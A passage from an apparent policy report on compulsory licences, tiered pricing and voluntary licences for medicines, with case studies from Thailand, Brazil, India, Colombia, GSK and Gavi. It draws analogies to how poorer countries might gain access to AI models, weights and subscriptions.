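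Weber and Mills think fear of reprisals is the main reason so few countries have tried. Igbokwe and Tosato disagree. They argue that a licence for the home market takes the same rights from the patent owner, yet governments have granted dozens of those. They blame the paperwork and, above all, the lack of profit for manufacturers. Apotex's experience supports them on profit, since a company with outside shareholders would have found it hard to justify selling at the cost of the ingredients.

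The comparison with home-market licences is less convincing. Thailand and Brazil, which granted several such licences, have large markets and experienced trade lawyers. Countries that must import their drugs are mostly smaller and more dependent on aid, so the same threat could worry them more.

Igbokwe and Tosato recommend that countries place orders together. Article 31bis already makes this easier for regional trade groups in which at least half the members are least developed countries. One member can import a licensed drug and pass it on to other members with the same health problem.

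### Prices and reprisals in four countries

Thailand granted seven licences between November 2006 and 2008: two for HIV drugs, one for the heart drug clopidogrel and four for cancer drugs. The price of efavirenz, an HIV drug, fell to about a seventh of its former level, and the price of clopidogrel fell to about a fiftieth. Baker cites estimates that the licences saved the government $370 million over five years and gave 84,158 more patients access to the drugs.

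Two patent owners and the US government responded harshly. Abbott, the American company that owned one of the HIV drugs, withdrew the new medicines it had been about to register in Thailand, including treatments for kidney disease and high blood pressure. The US government put Thailand on its "Priority Watch List" of countries it accuses of protecting intellectual property poorly, and ended duty-free entry for some Thai exports. Sanofi, another patent owner, threatened to sue the Indian company supplying the generics.

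No government brought a case at the WTO, and the head of the WHO confirmed that the licences were legal. Abbott later reversed its decision, after protests in many countries. But Thailand has not licensed a drug since 2008. Researchers attribute this partly to fear of more reprisals, but also to companies being more willing to negotiate and to the spread of voluntary licences.

Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz in May 2007. Merck, the patent holder, was charging $1.59 a tablet and had offered to reduce this to $1.10, while Indian generics cost 45 cents. Merck condemned the licence, but the United States did not impose trade sanctions. Brazil also wanted to make the drug itself, but its state laboratory did not deliver a version until 2009, partly because the patent left out details the laboratory needed.

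In March 2012 India's patent office granted Natco a compulsory licence to make Nexavar, a drug for liver and kidney cancer. Bayer, which owned the patent, was charging about 280,000 rupees a month, then around $5,500. Natco could charge at most 8,880 rupees a month, or about $175, 97% less. The office found that Bayer was reaching only a small fraction of the patients who needed the drug, that most could not afford it, and that Bayer did not make it in India. Bayer challenged the licence in court and lost. American officials criticised the decision in their annual report on intellectual property, but India was already on their watch list.

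Colombia, like other upper-middle-income countries, often misses out on voluntary licences. In 2016 it considered a compulsory licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib, and Dunn and colleagues report that American pressure included a threat to withdraw from Colombia's peace process. The government capped the drug's price instead. In 2024 it issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir, open to any qualified applicant, having forecast that costs would fall by up to 90%. The owners, GSK and its subsidiary ViiV, appealed.

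Reprisals have become rarer since the Thai case, according to Igbokwe and Tosato. But Wong, Cole and Kohler (2022), in *TRIPS Flexibilities and Access to Medicines*, read the American reports from 1994 to 2021 and found that the United States was still putting countries on the watch list for licensing drugs as recently as 2020. A listing is not a sanction, but fear of further measures may deter a trade minister from supporting a licence.

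### Licences threatened and licences granted

Dunn and colleagues found 149 attempts to license medicines between 2001 and 2024. They used the TRIPS Flexibilities Database, which the research group Medicines Law & Policy maintains, and added cases from their own search. They counted an attempt whenever a government announced or granted a licence, or someone formally asked for one.

| Countries | Attempts | Granted | Not granted | Pending |
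|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 43 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
| Developing | 94 | 61 | 26 | 7 |
| Least developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| WTO observers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 91 | 49 | 9 |

Least developed countries appear so rarely because most of them don't need licences. Between 2004 and 2009, 27 of them publicly used their exemption from drug patents instead.

High-income countries accounted for 54% of attempts at compulsory licensing between 2015 and 2024, up from 15% in the previous decade. These figures include requests that governments turned down or ignored, and high-income countries granted 18 of the 91 licences over the whole period. Many of the newer attempts came from patients' groups that wanted cheaper drugs for cancer or rare diseases, and others were responses to the pandemic.

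Even so, rich countries have used a power that some of them discouraged in other countries. During the pandemic, the US government authorised dozens of its contractors to use other companies' patents without asking those companies. In the University of Amsterdam's *Research reveals legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access* (2026), lead author Montgomery Dunn accuses rich countries of using these tools while trying to restrict poorer countries' use of them.

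Some supporters of compulsory licensing believe that threatening a licence achieves more than issuing one. Threats do sometimes work. In 2001 Brazil threatened to license an HIV drug owned by Roche, which then cut the price by a further 40%. In 23 of the 49 cases where no licence followed, the patent owner had made an offer: 14 price cuts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. Medicines Law & Policy's *New Database Documents the Power of TRIPS Flexibilities*, an older count, found such results for 12 of 20 licences that governments announced but didn't carry out.

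Licences still outnumber these concessions by about four to one in Dunn and colleagues' data. In an earlier study of 108 attempts, cited by Igbokwe and Tosato, 53 led to licences, 34 to price cuts or voluntary licences, and 21 to nothing. These counts can't settle the question, because they don't measure how far prices fell and they leave out threats governments made in private.

A threat probably works only if the company believes that the government will carry it out. Patients' groups and other campaigners, who can't grant licences themselves, started 32 of the attempts. Three of these ended in a licence and eight in a discount or donation. Brazil's threats were more credible because it had a state laboratory and could buy from India. Governments granted 70% of the licences attempted up to 2016 but only a third of those attempted since, although a quarter of the later cases are still undecided.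 If the rate stays this low, companies may take threats less seriously.

### The industry's argument about incentives

Drug companies object that compulsory licences take away the profits that pay for research. This argument is weak for the poorest countries, where companies earn very little, but stronger for rich ones. Vertex, which owns the main drugs for cystic fibrosis, charges hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient per year in many rich countries. Generic competition could cut the price by an estimated 90%. If several large European countries licensed these drugs, investors might reasonably put less money into new treatments for rare diseases. A licence in a low-income country would cost Vertex almost nothing, yet the company has refused to license generic makers to supply poorer countries.

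A country that licenses drugs also runs the more immediate risk that companies will stop selling new ones there. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 model of the Indian market for one class of diabetes drugs. In the model, consumers gained about $1 million when India licensed every drug in the class. They lost about $3 million a year when India licensed one drug and the makers of the others stayed out of the country in response. Abbott's withdrawals from Thailand show that companies sometimes react this way, though Abbott gave in to public pressure.

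### Vaccines and the missing know-how

Licences have worked best for pills, which a competent chemist can usually copy. Vaccines take special equipment and far more know-how.

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend several kinds of intellectual property for COVID-19 products, including the protection of undisclosed information. More than 60 countries came to support the proposal. The European Union and the drug companies that owned the products replied that compulsory licences were enough.

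WTO members' June 2022 decision was much narrower. It allowed developing countries to license patents on COVID-19 vaccines for five years, without first negotiating with the owners, and to export as much as they liked. It did not cover tests or treatments, and members later failed to agree on adding them. It also did not require any company to reveal how it made its vaccine.

Moderna's vaccine shows how much this omission mattered. In October 2020 the company promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which gave other manufacturers roughly what a compulsory licence would have. But Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech refused to share their know-how with the WHO's mRNA programme, which was preparing manufacturers in South Africa and 14 other countries. Baker suspects the companies wanted to avoid future competition, since the same technology may lead to profitable cancer treatments.

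Scientists at Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the programme, therefore worked from published information. In February 2022 they announced that they had made their own version of Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory. But this was 14 months after regulators first authorised the original, and Afrigen was still far from mass production.

AstraZeneca and the developers of Corbevax, another Covid-19 vaccine, shared their technology with a few manufacturers. Gurgula and McDonagh argue in *Proposal for a new Article 11bis in the WHO Pandemic Accord* (2024) that wider sharing would have saved lives in poorer countries. That is plausible, although new factories would also have needed scarce ingredients, trained staff and regulators' approval.

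### What a licence could obtain from an AI developer

A licence like those in Article 31 would get a country almost nothing from an AI developer. The article applies to "the subject matter of a patent", but a Brazilian company can't run Claude on its own computers because it lacks the weights, not because of a patent. If Brazil passed a law allowing everyone to copy Claude, the law would not give them the weights, which Anthropic would still hold.

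AI developers own patents. Google has one on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but its competitors build transformers anyway, so a government would gain very little by licensing the patent.

Patents on computer chips may matter more, since poorer countries are short of computing power. Article 31(c) allows compulsory licences for semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct. A government could therefore license a chip design for a public hospital's computers, but not for a local cloud company unless the patent owner was shown to have acted anti-competitively. Even with a licence, the government would face a more extreme version of the vaccine problem, because only a handful of factories in the world can make advanced chips, and their methods are secret.

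The closest equivalent of a compulsory licence for AI is probably permission to distil, which means training a model on another model's answers. Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models this way. A government could refuse to enforce such terms against its own companies, which can already buy the answers. The developer might object that TRIPS protects secrets against people who obtain them through a breach of contract, but it would have to explain how answers it sells to the public are secret. It could also close the companies' accounts, whereas Sanofi had no such way to cut off a factory in India. And a distilled model may not be as good as the original, while a generic pill contains the same drug as the brand.

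The threat of a licence has little force against AI companies for the same reason. Merck had to take Brazil seriously because Indian firms could supply the same drug for 45 cents. No other company can supply Claude, even if Brazil permits it. A ministry can threaten to use Kimi or Qwen instead, which it can do without a compulsory licence.

### Forcing a developer to hand over its weights

A government that wanted a model's weights would have to order the developer to hand them over. Weights fit the description of protected secrets in Article 39 of TRIPS quite well. The article covers information that is not generally known, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. But Gurgula and McDonagh argue that nothing in TRIPS forbids a government from compelling a company to share a secret. They point out that TRIPS expressly forbids compulsory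 licences for trademarks, so its drafters could have done the same for secrets.

The United States has stricter trade agreements with Singapore and Australia, under which neither country may force a patent owner to share know-how with a compulsory licensee.

Competition law offers some precedent for forcing a company to share trade secrets. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give its competitors secret technical information so that their servers could work properly with Windows. The order covered descriptions of how the programs communicate, but not the programs themselves. Microsoft eventually complied because it had a huge European business to protect. If Malawi gave Anthropic such an order, the company could stop serving Malawi instead of complying.

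Gurgula and McDonagh's proposal for vaccines is meant to solve this problem of distance. During a pandemic, a country in need or a regional technology centre would make a request. The WHO would list the products concerned and identify the countries where their owners are based. Those countries would then have to force the owners to transfer their trade secrets, know-how and clinical data to a suitable manufacturer. The requesting country would have to document that the manufacturer could do the work, and make sure the manufacturer paid the owner and kept the information confidential.

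Governments did not accept this. In the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 they defined technology transfer as "willingly undertaken", but kept any right they already had to compel it at home. In April 2023 the European Commission had proposed that owners disclose the information needed to make a product under an emergency licence, but only for the European Union.

The same mechanism for AI would depend mainly on the US government, because the strongest closed models are American. The government would have to order Anthropic or OpenAI to send its most valuable asset to a foreign ministry. Rich countries were unwilling to do this with vaccines during a pandemic that killed millions, and with AI they also worry about national security, so it is hard to imagine them agreeing.

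Safety is the better reason to object, because each ministry that received the weights would be another place from which they could leak. Gurgula and McDonagh rely on the recipient to keep what it receives confidential. That may be enough for a vaccine recipe, since a court can award the owner compensation for a leak, and the leak may even increase the supply of vaccine. But if criminals used a leaked AI model to attack a hospital, compensating the developer would not help the hospital.

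The government that made the request could also misuse the model. Under the vaccine proposal, a manufacturer qualifies by showing that it can make the product. A recipient of weights would also have to show that it could protect them and be trusted with them, and governments would probably disagree about who could be trusted.

Developers have a commercial interest in this objection, just as drug companies had one in warning that a licence would end research. A government doesn't have to take their word for it, because an independent institute could estimate the marginal risk. If the risk is small, safety is a poor reason to refuse a licence, but the country can then probably download a model that is nearly as good and has little need to compel a developer to license one.

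A compulsory transfer might still make sense for an older model that its developer is about to retire. Public open models would often have caught up with it, so the transfer would add little danger. A hospital system that had spent years testing its procedures on the model could keep using it instead of starting again. The developer would lose few sales, though it might worry that the weights would reveal something about how it builds its newer models.

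For current frontier models, an order to keep providing service would be safer than an order to hand over the weights. A service order could be modelled on Article 31, with reasonable payment to the developer and a court to settle disputes. But it would bind only the company, whose own government could overrule the order.

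## Tiered pricing for medicines and for AI services

A drug company can make a compulsory licence unnecessary by charging poorer countries less, which economists call tiered pricing. Tiered pricing usually raises the company's profits, and the company keeps its patent and chooses who gets the discount. AI companies have begun to price subscriptions in a similar way, most visibly in India.

### Why a seller charges poor markets less

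Suppose a company sells a drug in a rich market and a poor one, and each unit costs 1 to make. At a price of P, the rich market buys 100 − P units and the poor market buys 100 − 10P. Some rich buyers would pay almost 100, but nobody in the poor market would pay as much as 10.

In the rich market the company's profit is (P − 1)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50.5, halfway between the unit cost and the most anyone would pay. At that price the company sells 49.5 units and makes a profit of 2,450.25. If it had to charge the same price everywhere, 50.5 would still be its best choice, although no poor buyer could afford it. To sell to any poor buyers, it would have to charge less than 10, and its profit from both markets together would then be at most about 812.

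With two prices, the company keeps its price at 50.5 in the rich market and charges 5.5 in the poor one. Poor buyers buy 45 units, which adds 202.5 to the company's profit. Rich buyers pay the same as before, so nobody is worse off.

The company can easily lose this gain through diversion. If a trader buys extra units at 5.5 and resells them to rich buyers who would have paid the company 50.5, the company loses 45 on each unit. Losing 4.5 of its 49.5 sales to rich buyers this way, about 9%, would wipe out the entire gain of 202.5.

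| Arrangement | Units poor buyers get | Price they pay | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for both markets | 0 | – | 2,450.25 |
| Two prices | 45 | 5.5 | 2,652.75 |
| Two prices, 4.5 units diverted | 45 | 5.5 | 2,450.25 |
| Competing generic makers in the poor market | 90 | 1 | 2,450.25 |

The last row shows why critics prefer competition. If generic makers pushed the price in the poor market down to cost, poor buyers would get 90 units, twice as many as under tiered pricing. The original company would lose less than 8% of its profit and be no worse off than when it ignored the poor market. But the example assumes that generic makers want to enter the poor market and that their even cheaper drugs stay there.

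### The HIV drugs that came back to Europe

In May 2000 five large drug companies and several UN bodies started the Accelerating Access Initiative, in which the companies negotiated lower prices for HIV drugs with one government at a time. One of the five soon became part of GlaxoSmithKline, which sold three HIV drugs to Senegal, Ivory Coast, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Guinea-Bissau at 10% to 20% of European prices.

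In 2002 Belgian customs officers noticed discrepancies in a shipment from Senegal to a Dutch wholesaler. Shipping records showed that traders had sent 28 shipments of AIDS drugs back to Europe and gone unnoticed for a year, according to MSF's *Profiteers resell Africa's cheap AIDS drugs*. The drugs spent less than three weeks in Africa before returning through Paris and Brussels, writes McKerrow of the charity HIV i-Base. GSK had sold them for about $3 million, and they were worth about $18 million in Europe. Combivir, the main drug involved, cost about £0.50 a dose in Africa and £3.80 in Europe, according to Dyer's *Cost price drugs for developing countries are found in Belgian pharmacies* (2002).

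GSK said it had sold the drugs at cost. If so, it had no profit from African sales to offset its loss whenever a diverted box replaced a European sale. Patients lost more than GSK did, since nearly a quarter of the Combivir intended for Africans over the previous year never reached them, according to GSK figures reported in the Washington Post's *HIV Drugs for Africa Diverted to Europe* (2002).

Drug companies lobbied for protection, and in May 2003 the EU adopted a rule against importing drugs that had been sold at a discount to poor countries. The current version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016), covers drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A company can register a drug if its price in poor countries is below a set share of the price in rich ones, or close to the cost of production. It then has to put a special logo on the packaging. GSK also coloured some of its discounted tablets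 red. Customs officers can hold a suspicious shipment for ten working days, or twenty in special circumstances, while the authorities identify it. If the drugs are registered, the authorities seize them and can send them to a poor country or destroy them.

GSK and its HIV subsidiary ViiV were the only companies with drugs registered under the rule by 2016. Their sales under the rule fell from 2.1 million packs in 2006 to 4,765 in 2012, then recovered to about 91,000 in 2013 because of one drug sold to South Africa. The European Commission's *Annual Report (2012-2013) on the application of Council Regulation (EC) No 953/2003* (2014) attributes the decline mainly to customers switching to generics, some of which GSK had licensed. Nobody reported an attempt to bring the registered drugs back into Europe in 2012 or 2013. Customs authorities reported no cases in the next two years either, according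 to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016).

The rule may have deterred traders, but by then they also had very little left to divert. Generics were even cheaper and should have tempted them more, but were probably harder to sell without raising suspicion. In 2002, the Dutch and German pharmacists suspected nothing because the boxes contained genuine GSK drugs.

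### Tiered prices compared with generic ones

*A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) reviewed about ten years of tiered prices for several drugs and a vaccine. Some of the researchers worked for MSF, which campaigns for generics, but they also report cases in which tiered pricing did better. They cite an analysis of more than 7,000 purchases of HIV drugs by developing countries between 2002 and 2007. For 15 of the 18 drugs, the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price.

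Price changes over time show the effect of competition better than a single comparison does. In 2002 Abbott set a price of $500 a year for its HIV drug Kaletra in Africa and the least developed countries, and it kept that price for seven years. In August 2009 a generic became available for $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440. Novartis offered a malaria treatment "at cost" for $2.40 in 2001 and didn't change the price for five years. It then cut the price to $1.80 when donors could buy a generic version, and to $1.50 soon after a rival treatment came out at $1.00. Buyers had no way to check whether Novartis's costs had happened to fall each time a competitor appeared or $2.40 had been above cost for some time.

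Low tiered prices can also keep competitors out. Abbott supplied at least 80% of the Kaletra-type drugs that developing countries bought between 2006 and 2008, whereas generic makers supplied at least 80% of most other HIV drugs. Moon and colleagues say that others have questioned whether Abbott priced the drug to prevent competition. Patients gain from a low price at first but may pay more later if no competitor appears.

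Tiered pricing did better in small markets. In the early 2000s Eli Lilly began selling two drugs for resistant tuberculosis cheaply through a WHO programme, which approved fewer than 50,000 treatments between 2000 and 2008. No generic maker matched Lilly's prices. Cycloserine, one of the two, cost $0.14 a capsule from Lilly and $0.59 after Lilly stopped making it in 2008. Gilead charged $18 a vial for a drug for visceral leishmaniasis, a deadly parasitic disease, when the only generic cost $25. With so few patients, one producer that already had a factory could supply a drug more cheaply than several new ones.

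These exceptions also mean the average comparison somewhat overstates the case for competition. Researchers can compare prices only for drugs that have a generic price, and generic makers choose drugs with many buyers.

Later evidence mostly supports the 2011 review. Gilead charged $84,000 in the United States for a course of its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan, a discount of about 99%. But according to *Profits First, Health Second*, generic makers could profitably sell the drug for $150 to $300. The same article mentions 53 company schemes to cut prices in poorer countries. It is unclear how many patients these schemes helped, because 94% of the evaluations of them were of low or very low quality.

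### Vaccine prices through Gavi

Vaccines are harder to copy than pills, so competitors take longer to enter the market. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for the poorest countries with donors' money, negotiates a low price for them jointly. Around 2010 it agreed to buy GSK's new vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, for up to 72 countries. Moon and colleagues give the prices that different buyers paid.

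| Buyer | Price per dose |
|---|---|
| United States | $71 |
| Europe | $49–56 |
| Brazil | $16, falling to $7 over eight years |
| Other Latin American countries, buying together | $14.85 |
| Gavi countries | $7 for the first fifth of the doses, then $3.50 |

Under the agreement, Gavi countries paid an average of $4.20 a dose, about 6% of the American price. The vaccine cost an estimated $1 to $3 to make, so GSK probably still covered its production costs. But the agreement fixed the price for ten years, and competition might have lowered it further.

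Latin American countries buy vaccines through a joint fund run by PAHO, the WHO's regional office. The fund's contracts entitle it to each supplier's lowest price, but GSK refused to give it the price Gavi paid. GSK sold the same vaccine to Gavi in two-dose vials and to PAHO in single-dose vials, which presumably made it easier to argue that these were separate products.

The Gavi arrangement reached many countries without each having to bargain with GSK. However, it depends on donors, and a country whose income rises above Gavi's limit has to start paying for itself. In the early 2010s the heads of Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, promoted an international framework for tiered prices. *Could international compulsory licensing reconcile tiered pricing of pharmaceuticals* (Ooms, Forman and colleagues, 2014) describes campaigners' fear that the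 framework would leave less room for compulsory licences and generics.

### Why middle-income countries paid most

A poor person in a middle-income country can have less access than one in a poor country. To see why, change the earlier example so that a tenth of a country's buyers are like those in the rich market and the rest are like those in the poor one. If the company charges 50.5, it sells only to the rich tenth and makes 245. The most profitable price at which poor buyers would also buy is about 6, which would earn it 227. The company therefore charges 50.5, and the other nine-tenths go without.

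Inequality within a country matters as much to tiered pricing as average income. Brazil and South Africa are both middle-income countries, but they were among the ten most unequal of 182 countries in the ranking that Moon and colleagues use. A company could in principle charge less in public hospitals than in private pharmacies, but that would not help the many poor people who buy their drugs privately. In India and the Philippines, private sellers accounted for more than 70% of the market for tuberculosis drugs.

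Bargaining power explains much of the remaining difference in prices. In 2006 Honduras paid $7,775 a year per patient for Kaletra, while Brazil paid $1,380, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. Honduras had about a quarter of Brazil's income per person, but Brazil bought far more of the drug and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence. Abbott then offered $2,200 to 40 developing countries that it had left out of its lowest price tier, and cut this to $1,000 after Thailand issued a compulsory licence for the drug in January 2007. Dozens of other countries also benefited from the licence, for which Thailand suffered reprisals.

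Companies also group countries into tiers in odd ways. Bristol-Myers Squibb put southern Africa, which has the world's highest rates of HIV, in its more expensive group, charging $547 there for a drug that cost $412 in other developing countries, including a few with higher incomes. Where nobody pressed them, companies often had no tiers. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports that in 2011 the prices of widely used cancer drugs barely differed between Southeast Asian countries, although income per person was at least three times as high in some as in others.

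### Cheap and free AI subscriptions

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India for ₹399 a month, or under $5. Its standard paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, costs $20 a month in the United States. Techeconomy reported that Indians had downloaded ChatGPT more than 29 million times in 90 days but had spent $3.6 million on it, about 12 cents per download.

OpenAI soon offered ChatGPT Go outside India. TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT's cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* (2025) reports that the plan cost 75,000 rupiah a month in Indonesia and ₦7,000 ($4.71) in Nigeria, and that it was also offered in Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan, Honduras and Nicaragua, among others. Subscriptions in India doubled after Go launched there, according to an OpenAI executive cited in BGR's *The ChatGPT Subscription That Costs Less Than $5/Month Expands To More Markets* (2025). Revenue may not have doubled,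 since existing subscribers could switch to the cheaper plan.

In January 2026 OpenAI made Go available worldwide, at $8 a month in the United States. This was less than twice the Indian price, although average income in the United States is roughly thirty times India's. By comparison, GSK had charged Europeans five to ten times as much as Africans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), Go subscribers got ten times the free plan's messages with a fast model, but the slower model for harder problems and the coding tool came with the $20 Plus plan. This gives people who can afford Plus a reason not to switch to Go, much as GSK's different vials kept two groups of buyers apart.

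India also got temporary free offers, which were much more generous:

- In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity gave a year of its Pro plan, normally about $200, to the 360 million customers of the mobile operator Airtel.
- In October 2025 Google offered customers of Jio, a rival operator, 18 months of its AI Pro plan. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, gives its value as ₹35,100.
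- On 4 November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of Go.

Google's figure comes to ₹1,950 a month, or about $22 at the time, so the official Indian price was no lower than a typical American one. That makes the offer closer to a free sample than to a tiered price, and the free offers are now ending. Jio stopped offering the plan to new users in November 2026, according to Chouhan's *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (2026). The first free year-long subscriptions to Go have also ended, and users who don't cancel now pay ₹399 a month, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Perplexity's downloads in India fell sharply after its free offer, but its revenue rose, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026).

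People who can't pay can still use the free versions, which OpenAI is trying to earn money from in other ways. In August 2026 it announced ads for Indian users of the free and Go plans (IANS, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, 2026). It may also train its models on these users' conversations unless they opt out. A drug company gets no similar benefit from a patient who takes a discounted pill, so AI companies have an extra reason to keep prices low while they compete for users. Kanchwala reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some subscribers were offered a price of ₹99 a month for three months when they tried to cancel and said they were leaving for Google's Gemini because of the price.

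### API prices, resale and false locations

A clinic that wants to answer patients' text messages has to connect its own software to a model through an API rather than use a personal ChatGPT account, and the discounts mostly don't apply to APIs. The large American providers appear to charge the same API prices worldwide. OpenAI's rates for its office and coding tools likewise depend on the model and the amount of text, not on the customer's country. Processing data in a particular region can cost extra, which may affect a hospital whose government wants its records kept nearby.

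The risk of resale probably explains much of this. If OpenAI halved its API price in Kenya, a Nairobi company could open an account and pass on requests from customers in London. The traders who resold GSK's medicines had to move them by air, which took up to three weeks, while an API reseller needs only a small server and adds a fraction of a second to each request. Customs officers could look for GSK's red tablets, but resold API answers are the same as those bought at full price. The provider could look for accounts with unusually heavy use, but a large Kenyan hospital network might look the same.

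Personal subscriptions are harder to resell in bulk because each one has a login and usage limits. Local payment methods also make it harder for foreigners to get local prices. Indians can pay for Go through UPI, a national payment system that few foreigners use. Someone in Europe could still use software that disguises their location to pretend to be in India, as people have long done to get cheaper streaming services. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens with AI. But with Go at $8 in the United States, an American would save less than $4 a month, and OpenAI would lose no more than that. The small discount limits both diversion and the number of poor people who can afford the service.

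### Falling costs

Technical progress has cut the price of AI much more than discounts for poorer countries have. The Open Source Initiative cites a six- to fifty-fold drop over three years, or 45% to 73% a year, and costs now seem to be falling faster. ChatGPT Go costs roughly 45% less in India than in the United States, so even at the slow end of that range, a year of progress lowers prices about as much as the discount does.

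Suppose a health ministry spends $100,000 a year on AI that answers patients' questions. If it doesn't need better answers, the same work would cost about $30,000 two years later at the slower rate, or about $7,000 at the faster one. No company has to choose to charge the country less, because rivals can sell similar models and push prices down. Medicine prices usually fell like this only after generic manufacturers entered the market.

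Subscribers get less of the saving. Go still cost ₹399 a month a year after its launch, and OpenAI gave its users newer models instead of a lower price. The best models also remain expensive. Full access to OpenAI's most powerful model cost $200 a month in January 2026, more than forty times the Indian price of Go. Waiting for prices to fall therefore makes more sense for routine health questions than for defending a bank's network.

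### What a lower price leaves unsolved

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access regardless of what they had paid. A company can also end a discount whenever it chooses. A teacher who had planned a school year around Google's free plan could finish the year, but a colleague who joined Jio in late November would have to pay full price. If a company excludes a country from a cheaper tier, its government has no one to appeal to, and most governments have less bargaining power than Brazil had against Abbott.

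A ChatGPT Go subscriber also can't retrain the model the way Sunbird retrained Qwen. If OpenAI's models handle Acholi badly, lowering the price in Uganda doesn't improve their answers.

Eli Lilly's experience with two tuberculosis drugs suggests one way to keep prices low after a company loses interest in offering a discount. Before it stopped production, Lilly taught several generic makers in countries with high rates of tuberculosis how to make the drugs. By 2009 two of them had WHO approval for cycloserine, and although its price had quadrupled, it was still about a ninth of the British price. The handover worked less well for capreomycin, which still had no WHO-approved generic by late 2011. An AI company could likewise give customers of a cheap service the weights of a model it is retiring, without waiting for a government to compel it.

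## Voluntary licences limited by country or use

A patent owner can let other companies make its drug and choose the countries where they may sell it. Governments issued compulsory licences fairly often between 2003 and 2008, especially for HIV drugs. Baker reports that governments used these licences less after 2010, when the Medicines Patent Pool was set up to negotiate voluntary licences with patent owners. Some AI developers publish weights under similar limits, excluding a region, the largest companies or certain uses. AI developers have very few practical ways to enforce such limits, while drug companies have several. Meta, for example, lost control of its first LLaMA model about a week after announcing it.

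### How a territorial licence works

The patent owner signs a contract with each generic maker it chooses, and the contract lists the countries where that maker may sell. Licences for poorer countries are usually non-exclusive, so several makers can sell in the same markets and compete on price. The factory doesn't have to be in the country that needs the drug, so a company in India can make it for patients in Zambia.

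Each maker then develops its own version and must show a regulator, often the WHO or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that this version is as good as the original. The maker sets its own price and may owe the patent owner a royalty, usually a small percentage of sales, though some owners charge nothing.

The contract also contains measures against diversion. The maker typically has to use distinctive packaging and keep sales records that the owner can inspect. If the maker sells in a country that isn't on the list, the owner can end the licence and sue wherever the owner has a patent. These penalties could do serious harm to a maker that has spent years building a production line.

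Countries left out of a voluntary licence can sometimes issue a compulsory licence and buy the drug from a generic maker that already holds the voluntary one, according to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*.

### The Medicines Patent Pool

HIV treatment usually combines several drugs in one pill, and different companies may own the patents. If ten generic makers each needed permission from three owners, they would have to negotiate 30 contracts. If each owner and maker instead signed one contract with a shared patent pool, they would need only 13. The Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit organisation backed by the United Nations, has run such a pool since 2010, but it can't force patent owners to take part.

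HIV drugs licensed through the Pool have reached 148 countries, according to *Voluntary licensing of long‐acting HIV prevention and treatment regimens*. Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, estimated that the licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the Pool. They counted people with HIV in countries that gained access to a generic through the Pool, then compared the generic price with the discounted price the patent owner would have charged until the patent expired.

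Juneja and Gupta worked for the Pool, and they assumed that countries would otherwise have paid the owner's price. Some would probably have issued a compulsory licence, and others would have treated fewer people. In those cases the Pool saved less money than Juneja and Gupta estimated, although it may have saved more lives.

Burrone, Gotham and colleagues (2019) report in *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* that the number of people on HIV treatment worldwide rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017. The Medicines Patent Pool can account for only part of this increase, since it didn't exist for the first ten years and donors paid for many of the drugs.

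*TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on drug licensing, describes a model that Morin, who works for the Pool, and colleagues built to isolate the Pool's effect. For dolutegravir, now a standard HIV drug, the model predicts about 15 million extra years of treatment between 2017 and 2032, or roughly a million more people on the drug in an average year. It also predicts about 152,000 fewer deaths, with a range of 35,000 to 313,000.

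### Gilead's hepatitis C licences

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. In 2014 the American company Gilead, which owned the best new pills for curing it, began licensing them directly to Indian generic makers. Eleven companies eventually had licences to sell in 101 countries. They paid royalties but set their own prices, which could be well below Gilead's discounted price of $900 a course.

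The best evidence on what voluntary licences achieve comes from these drugs. *TRIPS to Where?* found only one study, by Simmons and colleagues, that measured the effect of such licences retrospectively. It compared treatment rates across many poorer countries over time and included licences that the Pool had negotiated. Each year, the licences led to treatment for about 54 more people per 1,000 diagnosed. The effect took a few years to appear and then grew.

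That is a real gain, but in an average year most diagnosed patients still went untreated, and many people with hepatitis C don't know they have it. A licence lowers the price of the pills but doesn't cover the cost of testing or doctors.

Gilead's list left out Brazil, China, Morocco and Thailand, middle-income countries with many hepatitis C patients. Malaysia, also excluded, issued a compulsory licence for sofosbuvir, the main drug. In response, Gilead added Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus to its list.

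### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, also from Gilead, prevents nearly all HIV infections with two injections a year. Until now, most people who wanted a preventive drug have had to take a daily pill, which many forget or stop taking. In October 2024, Gilead announced licences for six generic makers to supply 120 countries (Gilead, 2024). It signed these non-exclusive, royalty-free licences before asking any regulator to approve the drug for prevention.

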